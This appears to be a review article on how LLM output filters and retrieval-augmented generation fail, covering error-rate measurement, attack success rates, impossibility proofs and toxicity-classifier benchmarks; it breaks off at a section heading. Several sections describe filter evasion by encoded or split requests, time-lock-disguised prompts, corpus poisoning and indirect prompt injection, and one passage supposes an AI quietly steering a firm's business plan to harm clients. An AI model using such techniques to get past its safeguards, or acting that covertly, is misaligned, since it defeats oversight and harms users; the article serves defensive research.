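# Error rates and adversarial weaknesses of output filters and retrieval grounding in LLM systems

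## How filters and retrieval grounding work, and how their errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search products run on LLMs. Their output can be harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon, or false, such as a court case that never took place. Developers use filters, which are classifiers that look for harmful text and block it, and retrieval grounding, which reduces false output by making the model answer from documents fetched for the question. Both safeguards sometimes fail, and their published failure rates differ widely, mainly because researchers have measured different things in different ways.

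Harmful and false output both have roots in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet, and picks up both good and bad content. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST (2025)), notes that this second stage curbs harmful output but that attackers can try to recover what it suppressed. This is the reason for adding a separate filter.

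Hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods, have a more statistical origin. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted to text will make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a freshly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to fix this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Human feedback may add to the problem, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models that search for documents, so we cannot assume that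 retrieval removes the problem.

### Filters

A filter scores a piece of text by how likely it is to be harmful. Text that scores below a threshold chosen by the developer passes. If text scores above the threshold, the system can block it, flag it for review, or reroute it, for instance to a stronger filter or a different model. Many filters are themselves language models, trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. A guard model is a filter of this kind, usually released for others to use.

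Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. A common way to compare filters is to fix one error rate and measure the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several filters so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so they could compare how much harmful material each filter let through. If neither error rate is held equal, one filter can look stronger than another merely because its developer set it to refuse more.

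Filters also differ in where they sit. An input filter scores the user's request before it reaches the model, so a blocked request never gets an answer. An output filter scores the model's response. If it scores only the response, it can miss meaning that depends on earlier parts of the conversation. For example, if the conversation has set up innocent stand-ins for sensitive words, the response may seem innocent on its own. An exchange classifier avoids this weakness by scoring the response together with the conversation that led to it. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, it also replaces the input filter by first scoring the request alone, then scoring the growing response in small batches of tokens.

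Chatbots usually show their answers as they produce them, so an output filter has to judge unfinished text. A single flag stops the response, so one stray high score could cut off a harmless answer. Some filters guard against this by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens and flagging the response only when the signs of harm persist.

Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive, so developers often use a cascade, in which a cheaper filter screens everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first filter can be a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal numbers that the LLM has already computed while writing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on filters for Google's models, describes a cascade that sets two thresholds on the probe's score and sends exchanges scoring between them to a more expensive language model.

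In a cascade, the error rate of one stage is not comparable to that of the whole system. The system can tolerate a first stage that wrongly flags harmless text quite often, because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. In Anthropic's system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, while the system as a whole refused 0.05%.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval grounding is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a searchable index of Wikipedia to a text-generating model.

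Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the corpus, the collection of documents the system will search, into short passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is trained so that the vectors for a question and the passages likely to answer it point in similar directions.

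When a question x arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors fit it best. In the original design the weight given to a passage z is

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ),

where d(z) is the passage's vector, q(x) is the question's vector, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The system keeps the few passages with the highest weights (five or ten, when Lewis and colleagues trained theirs) and joins them to the question. The model writes its answer from the combined text. Many products then add citations, so that the reader can check the answer against the passages.

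*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, compares RAG to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of an obscure court decision, a model working from memory may produce a realistic but wrong date. With RAG, it can copy the date from the record. But each step can introduce an error. Splitting documents into passages can separate a rule from its exception. The search can return a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The model can also misread a good passage, or ignore it and answer from memory.

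Their example shows two of these failures at once. They asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the text contained the word "judge" nine times. It wrongly attributed the opinion to Wilgarten and then, in the next sentence, wrongly implied that a different judge had written it.

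A model given retrieved documents can still answer from what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Such answers raise accuracy, but a reader who wants to check them will find no support in the retrieved documents.

### Counting a filter's errors

Evaluators count a filter's errors by sorting exchanges according to whether they are harmful and whether the filter flagged them. True positives (TP) are harmful exchanges that the filter flagged, and false negatives (FN) are harmful ones that it let through. False positives (FP) are harmless exchanges that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless ones that it let through.

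Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of traffic that is actually harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose the filter catches 95 of the 100. The table gives the four standard measures for two versions of this filter, which differ only in how often they flag harmless exchanges.

| Measure | Formula | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of harmless items flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.4% (about 4,000 exchanges) | 0.05% (about 500 exchanges) |
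| False negative rate: share of harmful items let through | FN / (FN + TP) | 5% | 5% |
| Recall: share of harmful items caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | about 2% | about 16% |

Version A leaves 99.6% of harmless exchanges alone and catches 95% of harmful ones, and still about 98 of every 100 flags are mistaken. The reason is simply that harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one, so that a tiny share of the former swamps nearly all of the latter. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

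precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) ).

Even if version A caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would still be about 2%. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a detector. The same arithmetic applies to any filter that looks for something rare.

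It also explains why precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use. On a test set that is half harmful, version A's precision would be 99.6%. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a filter that never flagged anything on the invented service would be right 99.99% of the time.

The false positive rate depends on which harmless text the testers choose, but not on the base rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the report on an earlier Anthropic system, the same filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of another. Google's team counts false positives on ordinary traffic separately from those on harmless prompts likely to trigger a filter, which seems the sounder practice.

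Errors are also harder to count in live traffic, because nobody has labelled it. A developer can easily count refusals, and Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate, the share of all queries that the system refuses. The flag rate differs from the false positive rate because it includes correct refusals, but the two are close when harmful requests are rare. Version B flags 595 exchanges in a million, a flag rate of 0.06%, and its false positive rate is 0.05%. The false negative rate is much harder to measure, because finding the misses would mean reviewing the exchanges that passed. Estimates of it therefore tend to come from collections of known attacks or from people hired to break the filter, and they apply only to those attacks and those people.

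### Correct and supported

Counting errors works differently for retrieval grounding, where there are two questions: whether the claim is true and whether the cited source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for the second. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The reader may have to reason a little. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. The test deliberately doesn't cover whether the passage itself is accurate.

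A claim can therefore be true but unsupported, or false but supported. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany, and the table below extends the example to all four combinations.

| | The cited source supports the claim | The cited source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "The capital is Berlin", citing a page that gives Berlin as the capital | "The capital is Berlin", citing a page about Berlin's nightlife |
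| **The claim is false** | "The capital is Bonn", citing an outdated page that gives Bonn as the capital | "The capital is Munich", citing a page about Berlin's nightlife |

In a supported falsehood, the model has repeated its source, as its developer intended, but the source in the corpus is wrong. A study that checks only whether citations support the answers will count this as a success. If it checks only the facts, it will instead pass true answers whose citations don't support them.

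Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains false information or cites a source that does not support it. They class a correct answer with no citation as only incomplete. Sellers have used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that Magesh and colleagues found defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard while citing cases irrelevant to the question.

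Studies of citations also use the terms precision and recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of statements that have adequate support. A system can inflate its citation precision by attaching easy citations to trivial remarks. The choice of checker also matters, as some studies use human readers and others use a model to judge whether a passage implies a statement. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists several automatic methods, including one that first breaks an answer into single facts.

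Neither question covers whether the model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to produce it. A model may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training, then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The reader sees the same output either way. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for support afterwards. Even when the model cited as it wrote, up to 57% of citations in their experiment appeared to be attached after the fact. This may not matter much to someone checking a single claim, since the page does support it. It matters more to someone who takes the citations as evidence that the system answers from its documents, and expects it to keep doing so when they conflict with what it learned in training.

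### Attacks and how to count them

The error rates above describe ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the cases in which a safeguard fails. An attacker's options depend on what they control. NIST separates query access, the ability to send requests to a model, from resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, from everything to almost nothing.

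Filter evasion needs only query access. The user words a request, or steers the response, so that harmful text scores below the filter's threshold. Corpus poisoning places false or manipulative documents where a retrieval system will find them. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in the documents, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. The user is often the victim of both document attacks. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, but the distinction is useful because a poisoned document can succeed if its content is merely believed, without the model following any hidden instructions.

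A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Testers may try a fixed list of old attacks, which shows only whether a defence stops those attacks. They may instead design an attack against the particular defence they are testing, called an adaptive attack.

The usual summary of such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the result the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how little the number means by itself. What studies typically report, they point out, is the share of goals reached, and the number of tries allowed for each goal varies from one study to the next. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance of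 at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses to choose from for each request, while its rival scored 31% with one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2, an openly available model, with no jailbreak, and drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. If an attack success rate is reported without a budget in tries, hours or money, readers can't tell whether the attack was strong or the attacker just kept trying. They also need to know what access the attacker had, since a defence that holds against a stranger typing into a chat window may not hold against someone who can read the filter's scores.

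Somebody also has to decide what counts as success, and for large tests that is usually another model acting as judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The rate that the study can expect to report is then

t·α + e·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge detects 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, the reported success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, its reported rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge's errors differ between the two.

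Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues set eight target questions and counted a serious break only when an attack drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Counting any compliant sentence as a success will produce a much higher success rate against the same filter.

Small tests add sampling error, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines for cases where successes are rare. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, many attempts would succeed each day against a service that receives thousands of them.

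## What can be proved about filters and retrieval

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only under its assumptions. Most proofs about filters show that no filter of a certain kind can be perfect. For retrieval, one proof shows limits on what a search can find, and another shows how much poisoning a system can withstand.

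### Filters that judge text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, not as a classification task that better training will eventually solve. In computer security, defenders expect determined opponents and plan for some losses.

LLMs write code, and a developer may want to block code that does harm when it runs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class contains all behaviours or none. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, citing the long struggle to detect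 computer viruses.

The second argument concerns disguised text of limited length. It assumes that a model will rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the user can decode the result. The disguised answer is as useful to the user as the plain one, so Glukhov and colleagues count it as equally harmful. But any innocent-looking text might be a harmful one in disguise, and a filter that sees only the output cannot distinguish the two, so it must block everything or nothing. The argument requires a model that follows such instructions without mistakes, which the models of 2023 often could not do unaided. It also applies only to filters that see the output alone. An exchange classifier sees the user's instructions too, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this result does not cover it.

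Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is that a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect. This only works if the user already knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on whether the hard part is getting the pieces or assembling them, and Glukhov and colleagues think this has to be judged case by case. Their suggested remedies, controlling who has access to what and monitoring users as well as single responses, come from computer security.

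Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show exactly when the first argument applies. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and call a guard exact if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right verdict on every text. This is because any such algorithm can serve as an exact guard, and vice versa. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but bans on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would perform a harmful action are not. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

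Amer and colleagues show that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model writes in ordinary use. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else lets nothing harmful through and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of responses. The same reasoning works for any percentage below 100, so the theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. The argument doesn't show how to build such a filter, because nobody has a general method for listing the permitted texts.

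Amer and colleagues conclude that an exact guard exists in principle if a model's outputs have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many of them. Glukhov and colleagues' second argument rules out an exact guard for just such outputs. The two results are compatible because they define harmful output differently. Amer and colleagues treat a given text as either forbidden or not, whoever reads it, while for Glukhov and colleagues it depends on what the reader can decode, which is information the filter does not have.

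A low average error is also little comfort if attackers choose the inputs. Suppose that a share α of all uses come from attackers, that each attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and that each such output does damage of at least λ. The expected damage per use is then at least

α · σ · λ,

however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. This is one more reason to report the two kinds of error rate separately.

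Other parts of the system can sometimes enforce a rule perfectly. If an LLM writes a program and the developer runs it under a monitor that can observe and block every action, the monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, even though no guard could determine from the program's text whether it would attempt one. This suits AI agents that send emails or delete files, but it doesn't help when the harm lies in the text itself, such as instructions that a person will read.

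### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that runs on every exchange must use little computing power, so it is usually a much smaller program than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this gap in computing power is a weakness. Their main theorem, which is about input filters, assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internal workings, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to make, but opening one takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once does not speed it up. Cryptographers have proposed several versions since 1996 and widely use assumptions of this type, though they have not proved them.

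Given both assumptions, there are models for which no such filter works. A harmful request to one of these models can look exactly like an innocent one to any filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle, while the model has enough time to solve it and carry out the request. The user and the model don't need to share a secret, but if they do, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough and the result extends to much more powerful filters.

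The theorem proves that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs for the purpose. They concede in the 2025 paper that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside body imposing a filter without seeing inside the model needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out such a filter. They add that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have led to real thefts, such as a 2016 attack that took over $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Both points are fair, but some accounts overstate what they support. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any system that uses less computing power for safety than for capability, but the theorem does not show that a particular chatbot on sale today is one of the vulnerable models.

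The result for output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model does, but it also assumes that recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter has available. Ball and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a complex business plan which cuts costs by quietly steering the firm away from certain clients. The harm might become clear only once someone carries out the plan. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that an output filter cannot succeed if it has less computing power than the world in which people use the output. They also say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly written instructions for a weapon, which many output filters screen for.

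In a small experiment in the revised version, Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. These are poor results, but they are hardly evidence for the theorem, since nothing about the prompts made them impossible to detect. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report that harmful output fell as filters did more work and then levelled off above zero, but they used simple filters and identified harm by keywords.

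Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs computing resources comparable to those spent on capability, and that whoever does the filtering needs access to the model's internals. Anthropic and Google have already moved towards giving filters this access. The linear probes in their cascades use numbers from inside the model, so neither this theorem nor Glukhov and colleagues' arguments apply to them. These proofs therefore don't show that the probes must fail, though the probes aren't guaranteed to work.

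The 2025 paper also draws the philosophical conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, favour designs that do separate them. They split the requirement to be helpful from the requirement to be harmless and prove that the split is sound. The two results are compatible because proofs in the style of Villa, Kohno and colleagues derive the security of a whole system from that of its parts, while Ball and colleagues ask whether one of those parts, an external filter that uses little compute, can be secure at all.

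None of these theorems predicts an error rate. They do not distinguish a filter that misses one attack in a million from one that misses half, because both are imperfect. They also do not measure how much effort an attack takes. In Ball and colleagues' constructed model, a disguised request is easy to make, but someone attacking a real product must first find a disguise that the product's model can undo and its filter cannot. Only tests on deployed filters can show how long that takes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that trained classifiers can make evasion harder. The most useful advice is Amer and colleagues' proposal that a rule forbidding a system from ever producing a certain kind of content, defined by its meaning, should instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary.

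### What a search by vectors can find

Embedding-based retrieval represents questions and documents as vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that a fixed vector dimension (the number of entries in each vector) limits which combinations of documents a search can return.

Suppose that a corpus holds n documents and that each question has k relevant ones. For the search to be fully flexible, every possible set of k documents should come out on top for some question. Suppose also that the relevant documents must outscore all the others by a clear gap of at least 2γ, so that small disturbances do not change the result. Two different sets then need question vectors that lie at least a certain distance apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many. Counting them gives

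d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The table gives the minimum dimension for a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical.

| Documents in the corpus | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

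Most web-scale search uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest vectors in research have about 4,096. The theorem therefore rules out nothing until a question has hundreds of relevant documents.

The true requirement is higher than this minimum. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues ignored language and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, which no real system could do. Even so, they needed more than 18 dimensions to handle every pair from 100 documents, while the theorem requires only 4. From a curve fitted to small cases like this one, they estimated that 512 dimensions can handle every pair from about 500,000 documents, and 4,096 dimensions every pair from about 250 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that the web is too large for vectors of these sizes even under ideal conditions.

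Weller and colleagues argue that users increasingly ask questions that join unrelated things. This is their reply to the objection that nobody needs every combination, because most sets of documents answer no question that a person would ask. Their example, from the existing test set QUEST, asks for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand. QUEST has 3,357 questions, each with 20 relevant documents out of 325,000. There are about 7 × 10^91 possible sets of 20, so good scores on such tests are weak evidence about the combinations they leave out.

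Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test with very easy questions that cover many combinations of relevant documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, paired in nearly every possible way. The test measures recall, the share of relevant documents that appear within a given number of top results. Leading encoders, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to reach 20% recall even within the first 100 results. When the corpus held only the 46 relevant documents, the best recall within the first two results was below 60%, and no encoder found both right answers to every question within the first 20.

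The theorem does not explain most of these failures. Vectors optimized directly for the correct answers can represent all the pairs among the 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and the encoders had at least 85 times as many. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders must have other weaknesses. Training on similar questions raised one encoder's recall within the first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%. So LIMIT is better read as evidence that today's encoders use their dimensions badly on this kind of task than as a measurement of the mathematical limit.

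Other methods did better. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored almost perfectly because the questions repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the smaller version, BM25's score dropped by 89%, while one encoder's dropped by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google LLM, made no mistakes when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once. Giving a model every document is impractical for a large corpus, so developers usually let a vector search pick candidates and have a stronger model re-rank them. But the stronger model cannot recover a relevant document that the first search missed, so a RAG system may give an incomplete answer even when every claim in it is supported.

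The proof covers only systems with one vector per document. It does not show which combinations will fail, and it does not cover a search that may make a few mistakes.

### A guarantee against poisoned passages

The proofs so far concern what a safeguard cannot do, but *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves something a safeguard can do. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so a single poisoned passage can sway the entire answer. The paper's system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the others.

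For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, of which eight lead to the true answer and two to another. If an attacker replaces one of the eight, the vote is 7–3 at worst. Replacing two makes it 6–4 at worst, so the true answer still wins, whatever the attacker writes. Replacing three can produce a 5–5 tie, so the true answer is no longer guaranteed to win. Each replacement can take one vote from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up, so the result is safe as long as the lead is more than twice the number of replaced passages.

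Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token when it reads each passage. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far one passage can shift the total.

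Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test questions that a system provably answers correctly against any attacker, even one who knows exactly how the defence works. With one poisoned passage among ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions and 26–38% for questions with short free-text answers. Standard RAG has no certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so accuracy under an actual attack may be higher. Two existing types of attack succeeded against standard RAG in up to 100% of cases, but RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer in at most 15%. These trials cover only the attacks tested, as do trials of other defences against poisoning.

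The guarantee can reduce answer quality, and it slows the system down. On questions with short answers, accuracy without an attack was usually close to that of standard RAG, but in one setting it dropped from 69% to 62%. Quality fell more on longer texts. For short biographies, one model's quality score fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71, depending on the version. The system also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer. Letting the model read passages in groups of three recovered the lost 7 points of accuracy, but it lowered the certified figure because one poisoned passage then compromises a whole group.

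The samples were small, with 100 questions for each set and 50 for the biographies. A certified accuracy of 38% on 100 questions is compatible with about 29% to 48% on the wider population of similar questions. The calculation also requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate the system on a test set but not to determine whether an answer is safe when a user receives it. Voting protects whatever answer most of the clean passages support, even if it is a mistake that eight of them repeat.

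The guarantee's most important assumption is that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic for web search, where one attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. Their defence does not limit how many passages an attacker can poison, and certified accuracy falls as that number rises and is zero when five out of ten are poisoned.

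## Benchmark tests of toxicity classifiers and guard models

Since none of these proofs yields an error rate, researchers estimate error rates by running filters on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts already labelled harmful or harmless. Benchmarks take little effort to run and let researchers compare many filters on the same texts. But the estimates are only as accurate as the labels, and in this field many of the labels came from another classifier.

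### Toxicity classifiers

That classifier was Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a part of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, which at its peak processed 500 million requests a day. They point out that its scores are easy to misread, since a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, which is far from what a real website receives.

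LLM researchers adopted Perspective with *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 100,000 openings from real text. A tester has a model continue each opening and uses Perspective to score the continuation. Developers also used the scores to remove toxic text from training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the output of models detoxified in such ways. Detoxification lowered the measured toxicity, but where Perspective's scores were still high, human ratings differed substantially from them. Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to readers. If the same classifier filters the training data and scores the model, its mistakes do not show up in the model's score.

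Some of those mistakes fall on particular groups. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers flag African American English more often than English closer to white American usage. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes one likely cause, which is that classifiers learn human labellers' biases from the labels. Classifiers can also learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, because hateful text often names the groups it attacks. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

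Jigsaw retrained the toxicity model behind its Perspective API without announcing every change. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A drop in measured toxicity between two papers may therefore come from a change in the classifier and not from the language models.

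Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, and new users have been unable to apply since February. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore a text or check an old result. The 2026 review provides scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can keep studying the tool.

### Commercial moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Websites use these services to check comments and posts, and OpenAI's also screens text for ChatGPT. The test texts came from four collections, each split about evenly between hateful and harmless. The hate is mostly explicit in two collections and mostly implicit (expressed through stereotypes or insinuation, without slurs) in the other two. Each cell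 of the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments (explicit, long) | HateXplain (explicit, short) | SBIC (implicit, written by people) | ToxiGen (implicit, partly machine-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
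| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate listed for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks wrong. Hartmann and colleagues give its accuracy as 70.3%, which on a balanced set would imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

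Google's service missed very little explicit hate because it flagged most texts, including 58% and 77% of the harmless ones in the first two collections. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. No service was good at both catching implicit hate and passing harmless texts, although Amazon's came closest on SBIC.

Error rates for statements about some groups were higher than the averages. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The services also tended to over-block reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech, and they often missed hate against disabled people.

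A comparison between groups can mislead if the examples for one group are harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they changed only the word for the group in neutral sentences and compared the scores. Any difference in score must come from that word. They conclude that the services frequently rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

Most services ranked texts better than their accuracy suggests, so a different threshold would have avoided some of the errors. The customer usually sets the threshold, often with little guidance. The rates in the table describe each service at one threshold setting in 2024.

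### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

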